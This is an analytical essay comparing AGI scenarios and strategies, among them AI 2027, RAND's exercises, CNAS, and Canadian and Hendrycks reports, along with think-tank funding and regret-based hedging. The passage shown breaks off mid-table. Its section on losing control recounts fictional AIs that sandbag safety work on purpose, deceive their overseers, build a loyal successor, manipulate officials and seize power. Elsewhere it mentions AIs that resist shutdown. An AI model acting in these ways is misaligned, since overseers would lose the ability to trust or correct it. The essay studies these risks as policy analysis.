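*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so each system helps to build the next. China steals a model in February 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers in March, and superintelligence arrives in December. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down. The writers worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project's web edition gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and recommends neither ending as a plan.

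Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, is more of an argument than a story. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that huge numbers of AI systems doing AI research could then compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year. He expected the US government to start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the United States to stop China from stealing its AI secrets, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe.

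*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has no plot. It argues that a state rushing toward AI dominance can threaten its rivals' survival if it keeps control of its AI, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by covertly spoiling its training runs or by attacking its data centers, and this threat would deter any state from openly bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and give outsiders some view of what happens inside them. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from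 terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

In *AI 2027*, an attempt at this kind of sabotage mostly fails. After the theft, the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading developer, but China has already cut its main site off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. A fictional failure proves nothing about real data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues do rest their case on the "relative ease" of sabotage. If states can protect their main projects against hackers, deterrence would depend more on the threat of bombing, which leaders would be slower to carry out and rivals would be less likely to believe.

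### Five points of comparison

| | Think-tank sets | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | A matrix, a set of phases or a single crisis | One dated path with two endings | One path through the 2020s | A strategy without a story |
| **Probabilities** | None | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians | AGI by 2027 plausible, without a number | Argues from incentives rather than odds |
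| **Misaligned AI** | One case among several | Drives the plot | A danger that haste makes worse | One of three threats, with rival states and terrorists |
| **Who acts** | Presidents and their advisers | A company, then the AI itself | AI companies, then a government project | Rival states |
| **Success** | American power, or avoiding disaster | People stay in control | The United States and its allies lead, with time for safety | Nobody dares to seek dominance, and terrorists go without |

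The think-tank scenarios deliberately omit probabilities. CNAS, for example, takes AGI as given, which leaves officials without a deadline. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' sense of the deadline shaped their advice. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gives readers a date to plan around, although that date may be wrong.

The scenarios differ more in who acts than the table suggests. In RAND's exercise, a human expert briefs the players. In the race ending of AI 2027, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking for hours a day by December 2027 to Agent-5, OpenBrain's newest system, which is quietly steering them. The Principals Committee presumably still meets, but the AI it should be worried about is helping to write its advice. RAND could rehearse this situation fairly cheaply by giving players an AI adviser and telling only some groups that it might be working against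 them.

The think tanks also disagree among themselves about what counts as success. "The New '90s" counts a commanding American lead as a win. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect the same lead to invite sabotage, and Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, also put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. On this point, RAND's publications fall on both sides of the divide between the think tanks and the AI-safety community.

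### Losing control, with a plot and without one

AI systems end up in charge in both "The AGI Coup", one of RAND's eight futures, and the race ending of *AI 2027*. In the RAND paper, Pavel and colleagues decline to say how the takeover would happen, whereas *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes it almost month by month.

In September 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4, which has learned to care about succeeding at its tasks and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. An older model helps catch it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. But the probes give false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the safety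 team's memo, and the government sets up an oversight committee with the company. In October the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The company then makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. In November a frightened Chinese leadership offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development, and the president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrible new weapons, while Chinese systems tell their own commanders the same about America. Both armies remove people from decision-making. The two sides' AIs negotiate a peace in 2029 that replaces them with a single system loyal to neither country, and in mid-2030 that system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

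The race ending is more useful than "The AGI Coup" because a reader can disagree with any of these steps. If one committee member had changed sides in October, the vote would have been tied. Officials can ask what evidence would have moved that member, who appointed the committee and whether it could have ordered a shutdown. Such questions don't apply to "The AGI Coup", because nobody in it makes a decision that could have gone the other way.

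*AI 2027* also raises a problem that RAND's exercises miss, which is how to decide on a shutdown when the evidence is ambiguous. In August 2027 of the scenario, American officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centers if they detect anything suspicious. Two months later they have many reasons for suspicion but don't use the system. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the ability to carry out shutdowns, but their briefing began with 26 people dead. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide based on a memo and some ambiguous measurements. Nobody has been hurt, and stopping might give China the lead. A shutdown plan would need to state in advance what evidence is enough to act on.

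This much detail can make a scenario easier to dismiss. The AI Futures Project compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes a specific strategy anyway because it thinks that saying only that the AI would find some way to win would lose much of the project's value. It does hold back in places, for instance by having Agent-5 get its way through ordinary lobbying done extremely well, not through a power to talk anyone into anything. The writers expected readers to scoff at anything stronger. But a reader who finds the robot factories or the final massacre absurd may also dismiss the October vote. "The AGI Coup" contains much less that a skeptic would find absurd.

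*AI 2027* also states an assumption that its plot depends on. Its earlier models reason in written English, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. The AI Futures Project expects this technique to become worthwhile by about April 2027. It says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful. RAND's eight futures mostly lack signposts like this one, which an official could check by asking the leading companies each year whether their models still reason in readable text.

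### What a date makes possible

*AI 2027* gives dates, so its writers can check its forecasts against events. They first estimated that actual progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to nearer 75 percent. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace throughout, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75 percent, around November 2027. Superintelligence would slip to about May 2029 or November 2028. These timelines are still very short, which an official who heard only that the scenario was running late might not realize.

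Extending the grade at a steady percentage may also be wrong. The forecast up to 2026 mostly continues existing trends in computing power and test scores. In 2027, AI systems start to accelerate their own development, and the AI Futures Project thinks that year's events could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The grade for 2025 therefore covers the best-grounded and least disputed part of the story, and provides very little evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would deceive its makers.

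The acceleration can be at least partly checked. The scenario needs AI that by March 2027 can complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take 16 hours or more, but at the easier standard of 50 percent reliability. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, a year later. Reaching even one working year would take four more doublings. Sixteen hours is a minimum, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, but steady progress at the recent rate would miss the scenario's date by a wide margin.

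The scenario also predicted that its leading company would have $35 billion in revenue in 2026. That was a good guess, since The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds a dangerous model from the public in January 2027, and Anthropic had already done so with Mythos Preview nine months before that date.

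The forecast for China looks much less accurate. In mid-2026, the scenario has China's leader begin to nationalize AI research and direct more than 80 percent of new chips to a giant site at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The public record for 2026 shows a leadership mainly interested in putting AI to use. A secret program is possible, but a data center on that scale would be hard to hide. A single figure for pace doesn't capture this error, which matters more than a few months' delay because fear of DeepCent is why the committee votes to continue.

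The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was the single most likely year for AGI when the scenario appeared, but the writers' median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note added in November 2025. A forecaster can consistently think that no year is more likely than 2027 and that AGI will probably come after it. The title doesn't make this distinction clear, and many readers will have missed it.

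Nobody can grade RAND's eight futures like this. If the United States gains from AGI, two of them will look right, and if China gains, two others will. A matrix prepares officials for more kinds of trouble than one story can, and a government that planned only for *AI 2027* would be badly placed if AGI turned out to be cheap and widely available. But Pavel and colleagues will learn little from events about whether their reasoning was sound, and a planner can't tell from the matrix which future to worry about first. Kokotajlo and colleagues can find out where their public predictions were wrong and correct them, and they have already moved their timelines.

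### Common habits and a Canadian hybrid

The two traditions borrow from each other despite their different styles. Kokotajlo and colleagues use RAND's scale of security levels to describe how well OpenBrain protects its models. One of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Hendrycks and colleagues take Herman Kahn as a model for thinking about the unthinkable. Players in RAND's games have spent hours fighting rogue agents, a subject that came from AI-safety research. The two groups also share some donors.

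Canada's government helped produce a set of scenarios that belongs to both the national-security and AI-safety groups. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, eight days before *AI 2027* appeared. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

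The organizers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gave 30 possible futures, and they chose five, all set in 2030.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, and more controllable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | Short of AGI and mostly controllable | Dependence on AI, or a sudden jump to AGI |
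| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

This think-tank matrix is built around the AI-safety community's central question, whether people can control the technology. None of its three variables is the geopolitical result, which avoids a flaw in RAND's grid. The organizers left out a world with AGI but no superintelligence because they assumed, as AI-safety writing does, that many fast copies of an AGI would produce superintelligence almost at once. That excludes the period in which, according to CNAS, armies and companies would be struggling to make AGI useful.

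Cass-Beggs and da Mota also say that human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence comes soon. They kept two scenarios that depend on such control because some companies and officials are aiming for it. Readers can therefore tell which scenarios the two writers take most seriously, which they can't do with RAND's grid.

Hyperpower shows how much a planner's view of a scenario depends on their country. If its single superintelligence is American, the scenario is roughly "The New '90s". Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a risk of permanent tyranny even then, because a small faction in the company or the government could take control of the system. They suggest that citizens of established democracies might be safer with the most powerful AI under international control. Canadian planners may see the danger more easily than American ones because Canada can't expect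 to own the winning system.

Their advice on Rogue ASI goes further than any in the American scenario sets. They want no one to develop AGI until a legitimate body has judged the risk tolerable. They also want emergency plans for destroying a data center or shutting down much of the internet. But they trust prevention more, because a system clever enough to be dangerous might talk people out of acting in time. Agent-5 does much the same to its overseers in *AI 2027*.

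### RAND's attempt at a settlement

In March 2026 RAND tried to bring the two sides together. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security arrangement stable enough to give governments the chance to work out that coexistence. This keeps each side's main concern, since the AI-safety community has mostly worked on coexistence and the security institutes on stability.

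The best part of the argument is the claim that safety and security depend on each other. The October vote is a good example of safety depending on security, where fear of China leads the committee to keep using Agent-4 despite having reason to distrust it. Security also depends on safety, since no treaty between governments would hold for long if they lost control of the systems they had promised to restrain.

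A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai welcomes the paper as a contribution "at a moment of impasse". It stresses keeping humanity's options open and treats AGI as more than a technical alignment problem. This is modest evidence that the paper's framing can appeal to readers in other countries, since a Chinese reader would have found much less to like in a plan for American victory.

The framework can't supply a schedule. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, ran into the same problem when three of the *AI 2027* writers looked for agreement with two prominent skeptics. The three expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. The skeptics expect gradual, year-on-year change like that from earlier technologies. If change is gradual, governments could negotiate a security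 arrangement, test it and repair it. If it is fast, they might have to settle for whatever Washington and Beijing could agree on in a few months, and people who want the same two things would still disagree about whether to slow AI down in the meantime.

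## Who pays for the scenarios and whether it shows

Some philanthropists who fund AI-safety research also fund RAND's work on AGI. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues name eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They state that donors have no influence over RAND's findings or recommendations. In their report on the eight futures, Pavel and colleagues mention only gifts from unnamed RAND supporters and income from operations.

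### What the institutes disclose

RAND's support is less varied than the eight names suggest. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are also the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of tax filings, shows that Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024. That is nearly four-fifths of the $50 million recorded from all grantmakers since 2020, although gifts from individuals may be missing.

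Contributions to RAND rose from $32.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year to $96.7 million in 2025, or from 6 to 17 percent of total revenue, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Donors attached restrictions to about three-quarters of the 2025 amount, and the accounts don't show how much went to AGI. Federal agencies still provide much more money, including 92 percent of RAND's American contract and grant revenue in 2025. But the AGI center relies partly on gifts, so donors matter more to the scenarios than their share of RAND's total revenue suggests. RAND lists 19 supporters of the division that houses the center, and none is an AI company or a defense contractor.

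CNAS has a more mixed group of donors. In the year to September 2023, it received at least $500,000 each from Northrop Grumman, Open Philanthropy and an Air Force office. Google's charity, the Japanese embassy and Georgetown University's CSET each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Open Philanthropy has also recommended a three-year grant of $5.1 million for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance.

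CSIS's *Our Donors*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists contributions of at least $250,000 each from Amazon, the chip designer Qualcomm and several defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin and RTX. Google, Microsoft and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in its top funding band. All four governments have a direct interest in what CSIS writes about China.

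The Atlantic Council takes more money from Pentagon contractors and foreign governments than any other American think tank, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX each gave it more than $100,000 in 2024. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy and regularly criticizes such funding, but its figures come from the think tanks' published donor lists.

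In these lists, "$250,000 and up" could mean $250,000 or several million, and a donor to the whole institute may have had nothing to do with a particular report. CSIS promises in *Financial Information* to disclose support for specific projects on the publications themselves, which is more useful to a reader judging one study.

### Foresight that governments pay for

The US government used to commission more of this work. From 1973 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American military power with its rivals', and it often paid outside researchers for long-range studies. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed but asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities.

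The intelligence community's *Global Trends* reports, which looked up to 20 years ahead, had appeared about every four years since 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she was closing the group that wrote them. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. The office did not release the draft, so outsiders could not check the claim.

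*Global Trends* shows that public money does not guarantee independence. A sponsor rejected a finished draft partly because of its content, and no one has shown that RAND's donors have done as much. Private funding lets researchers publish work that officials dislike, but it also gives wealthy people more say in which dangers the government hears about. RAND's *How We're Funded* describes philanthropy as a way to address questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, and AGI was probably such a question in 2023.

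### The dispute over RAND and the Biden order

RAND's donors became a political issue in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner (Fortune, 2023).

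In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30. The drafts were particularly for the section that required developers of powerful models to share information about their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later said that its president, Jason Matheny, had no role in writing the order.

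The same month, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its plan to fund outside research on AI safety. Press reports named RAND as an expected recipient. The lawmakers complained that the agency had not explained how it would choose whom to fund, and that AI-safety researchers often cited one another without enough criticism from outside experts. They did not accuse RAND of changing its conclusions for donors.

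Senator Ted Cruz went further in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in September 2024. He noted that the order included all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to Congress about six weeks before Biden signed it. He also pointed to $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, and linked the order to what he considered a government campaign to censor Americans.

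Some of Cruz's letter is inaccurate. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. But there was a financial connection, because Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led.

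Whether donors influenced RAND is a separate question from whether RAND influenced the White House. There is good evidence that RAND did, and RAND admits some of it. But Alstott's testimony was public, and governments often adopt advice from think tanks. To show that donors had shaped the order, Cruz would also have needed evidence that RAND would have given different advice without their money.

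### Questions, people, framing and findings

Donors can influence research through the questions they fund, the people they support, the way a problem is framed or changes to the findings. There is strong evidence that they influence the questions. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. Such requests can be quite specific. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* reports that in 2024 Good Ventures gave CNAS $1.9 million for AI policy and governance, and the Carnegie Corporation gave it $505,000 for a project on US-China competition in emerging technologies.

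The timing at RAND is also consistent with funders influencing what gets studied. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, two months before RAND launched its AGI work. The gift may not have paid for that work directly, and philanthropies normally fund research on questions they choose. Any harm would come from other questions going unfunded, and those are hard to identify because there are no reports on them.

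Donors have also openly backed particular people. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and said it had been impressed by his earlier work. He used the money for a research fund and a program to train people in technology policy. Matheny was also on the board of the Horizon Institute, which has placed fellows in federal agencies and at RAND with Open Philanthropy's support.

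The practice extends into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, which then depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. Buchanan helped design the controls on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Donors with other interests have done much the same. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an AI investor, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

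Money may not have changed any of these people's minds. As the Washington Examiner notes, donors often choose people who already agree with them. That choice can still change what officials read. Suppose 17 of 50 researchers worry mainly about loss of control, and each researcher writes one report a year on their main worry. Loss of control is then the subject of 34 percent of reports. Now suppose a donor funds ten of the researchers, nine of them from the worried group, and the money lets each of the ten write three reports a year. The share rises to 35 of 70 reports, or 50 percent, even though no one has changed their view.

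A sponsor's influence on framing is harder to document, and the best example is not about AGI. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a study of drone exports. Michèle Flournoy, then head of CNAS, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was "what you had in mind", according to emails described by Responsible Statecraft. The ambassador praised the finished study, and CNAS published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones was pushing countries toward China. The Emirates had approved the plan for a study whose argument suited them. But the emails don't show that the researchers would have reached a different conclusion with another sponsor.

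There is no public evidence that a donor changed a finding in any of the AGI scenario sets. RAND's statement that donors have no influence is only an assurance. RAND's own analysts interpreted the Robot Insurgency notes, and the two reviewers whom Smith and colleagues thank also worked at RAND. Outsiders could test part of the statement if RAND gave anonymized notes to researchers with different funding to see whether they drew the same lessons.

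### Whether the texts follow the money

If donors strongly influenced content, institutes with safety-minded donors should write more about loss of control, and those that rely on industry should write more about competition between states. The table compares some of their main works. It lists the report's own donors for Robot Insurgency and the donors to the institute or program for the other works.

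| Work | Known donors | Loss of control | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | AI-safety philanthropists | The whole crisis | Important while China is a suspect |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Same program | Part of the players' debate | The whole crisis |
| RAND, eight futures | Unnamed supporters | Central to one future | Central to most |
| CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* | AI-safety, defense, technology and government donors | One of five mechanisms | The main subject |
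| CSIS, *Algorithmic Stability* | Defense and technology companies, governments, foundations | Not tested | Crises between nuclear powers |
| Atlantic Council, "Three worlds in 2035" | Defense companies and governments, among others | Absent | Prominent, but not over AGI |

There is some evidence that funding shapes the scenarios. Loss of control is most prominent in RAND's work and absent from the Atlantic Council's fiction. But RAND's work varies more than its funding does. Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, came from the same program as Robot Insurgency, but the crisis in Two Moonshots is a race. Frelinger and Mueller propose neither racing nor slowing down, a strategy that does not obviously serve the interests of either kind of donor.

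The two kinds of donor also overlap. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a $2.5 million gift to RAND in May 2025 that helped pay for a new center for the study of China. Moskovitz and Tallinn worried about AI risk and also invested in Anthropic, although Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. Anthropic could benefit from a scenario that ends with calls for partnership between the government and AI companies, but could lose money from one that ends with calls for strict testing. Knowing who the donor is does not show which ending the donor would have wanted.

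Four institutes are too few to show whether funding affects the scenarios. Suppose RAND and CNAS count as having safety-minded donors, and CSIS and the Atlantic Council do not. If the four are ranked by how much they write about loss of control, there are six possible pairs for the top two places, so RAND and CNAS would take both by chance one time in six. Counting more reports from the same institutes would add little, because reports from the same institute share staff and donors.

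Other differences between the institutes could also explain the pattern. CSIS ran its games in early 2023, before most security officials had thought about AI agents. The Atlantic Council asks about the whole world and has less room for any one technology. RAND has a long history of studying unlikely disasters, which may be why AI-safety donors chose it. The donor lists also cover different years, and some don't match the year the institute did the work.

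A better test would follow the same researchers before and after a large gift. Four of the researchers who wrote the eight futures had already written about AI and geopolitics in 2023, and the later report gives more attention to AGI and to losing control of it. But ChatGPT spread widely and AI models improved a great deal between the two studies, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of money. RAND could make it more informative by publishing what each gift was for and which proposed AGI projects found no funder.

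## Hedges and measures that hold in every scenario

Officials can use the scenarios without deciding which one is right by looking for hedges that would help in most of them. A no-regret option must be worth taking in every scenario.

### Five problems as a checklist

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five problems that AGI could create for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the following month:

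1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts in power.** Countries that adopt AGI widely might overtake those that don't, for example because it favors forces that search over forces that hide.
3. **Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step.
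4. **Artificial entities with agency.** An AGI might act independently and resist being turned off.
5. **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might start a war, even if governments are wrong about what it can do.

When the Pentagon was about to write a new National Defense Strategy, Mitre suggested using the list to check how well the strategy dealt with AGI. A crash program to reach AGI first, for instance, mainly addresses wonder weapons. It might also help with shifts in power if American companies and armed forces adopted AGI quickly. But it would not help stop nonexperts from building weapons, and it would give China more reason to attack and leave developers less time to make sure they could control the system.

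Mitre warns that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of his research. He and Predd therefore caution against optimizing for a single future.

Mitre's own advice carries this risk. He wants the government to understand the technology, experiment with military uses and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. The experiments would include looking for paths to a wonder weapon. If Chinese intelligence learned of that search, the discovery could add to instability, one of the problems on his list. The checklist can expose such a conflict, but it assigns no weights to the problems, so officials need another way to decide which loss to accept.

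### Choosing by regret

RAND's method of robust decision making can help when experts disagree about probabilities. Analysts test each strategy in many possible futures and calculate its regret in each one. Regret is the best payoff any available strategy could earn in that future, minus the payoff of the strategy being tested. One simple rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

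The payoffs below are invented. In the first future, the country that reaches AGI first keeps its lead. In the second, others soon catch up, and in the third, developers lose control of AGI. Each cell gives the American payoff, with the regret in parentheses.

| Strategy | Lasting lead | Fast following | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −10 (13) | 13 |
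| Build resilience | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 |
| Restrain | 0 (10) | 3 (2) | 3 (0) | 10 |

Accelerating is the best choice if the lead lasts, but it scores 13 points below restraint if developers lose control. Resilience never scores more than 4 points below the best choice, so the rule selects it.

Suppose that accelerating earns 30 if the lead lasts, and nothing else changes. The largest regrets become 13 for accelerating, 24 for resilience and 30 for restraint, so the rule selects accelerating. It switches from resilience to accelerating when that payoff passes 19. Whether resilience is a good hedge therefore depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, which experts disagree about.

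The result also depends on how much resilience slows a country down. The second calculation triples the prize but keeps the payoff of resilience at 6. If a resilient country could still expect 60 percent of the prize, its payoff would be 18 and its largest regret would be 12, so the rule would select resilience again.

The rule takes no account of likelihood. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 30, and officials put its probability at 10 percent, that of fast following at 60 percent and that of loss of control at 30 percent. With resilience back at 6, the average payoff is 4.2 for resilience, 2.7 for restraint and 2.4 for accelerating. The rule would then select accelerating, which has the lowest average, because of its large payoff in an unlikely scenario. Officials who can agree even roughly on probabilities should use them.

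Two RAND studies suggest how analysts might replace some of these invented payoffs. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared an economy that limits AI to tools with one that allows AI agents able to do human work and copy themselves. In the simulations, the economy with agents was on average about 3.6 times as large as the other by 2045, though some extreme results raised that average. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points a year, which over 20 years would make the economy with agents about 1.7 times as large.

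Sytsma estimates that giving up agents would make sense only if benefits outside the model, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output. The estimate assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so it measures the regret from restraint in a future where restraint proves unnecessary and leaves out the futures in which restraint would prevent a disaster.

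*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the economic case for resilience. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems, but in a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If accidents become common, a country's success will depend on what it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents.

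Suppose one country gains 10 a year from AGI and loses 4 to accidents. A more resilient country adopts AGI two years later, also gains 10 a year and loses only 2. It starts 12 behind but catches up by 2 a year, so it draws level after six years. But if the early adopter's head start makes its annual gains keep growing, resilience may not be enough to close the gap.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller developed resilience into a national strategy, AGI Rideout, which RAND published in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy's two main parts are making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly.

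In nuclear strategy, a country with missiles hidden in submarines does not have to fire at the first warning, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Its enemy also has little to gain from striking first. A resilient AI industry could discourage a Chinese attack in the same way.

Mazarr uses the same analogy for a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure. The strategy also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs.

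Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas this plan depends on both sides being ready to launch one. He also doubts the threat is credible, since neither side could hit hundreds of the other's AI targets without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack.

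But an AI system that survives an attack is less useful for deterrence than a surviving nuclear missile, because an older missile can still destroy a city, while an older AI may be of little use against a rival's much better one. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of Rideout, points out that nuclear weapons do not improve themselves, while AGI might. In that case, riding out the transition could merely postpone defeat. Mazarr avoids this problem by assuming that progress will be gradual and uneven, but he accepts that a single decisive threshold would change the situation.

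Unlike a submarine, a model can be copied, so developers can protect it from destruction by storing it in several places. But each copy gives spies another target. If every site had an independent 2 percent chance of having the model stolen in a year, ten sites would have an 18 percent chance of at least one theft.

Deterrence also requires an identifiable attacker who fears retaliation. Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile to its launch site, but investigators may not be able to trace a cyberattack. The threat of retaliation might be useless against a rogue AI. Backup power and spare communication networks would still help in both cases, so this part of the strategy doesn't depend on the analogy.

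Even defenses can look threatening, because a well-defended country might feel safer striking first. That was partly why the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972. Chinese officials could likewise see protected American data centers as a threat, particularly when American analysts are discussing how to bomb Chinese ones. Mazarr's promises of restraint would help only if Beijing believed them.

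According to the blog review, Rideout would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, at a cost Frelinger and Mueller consider relatively low. The reviewer sees a contradiction in relying on intelligence about China's AI while arguing that nobody can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. A partial answer is that armed forces have to test and deploy new weapons, which often leaves more evidence than a training run does, though this is less true of cyberweapons.

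The cost of protection is uncertain, but it could be large in absolute terms and still low by the industry's standards. If protection added 2 percent to the $650 billion that four American companies announced for AI in 2026, it would cost $13 billion a year.

### Measures that recur

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made similar recommendations before RAND published the results of its exercises. It examines three emergencies: a loss of control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users evading a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Six measures come up repeatedly in the paper and the scenario sets.

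| Measure | Where it comes up | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI capabilities | Two Moonshots, CNAS's 2025 and 2026 reports, Mazarr, Wasil and colleagues | Companies lose some secrecy, and spying abroad can provoke a rival |
| Attributing attacks | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Mazarr | A confident but wrong answer could start a war |
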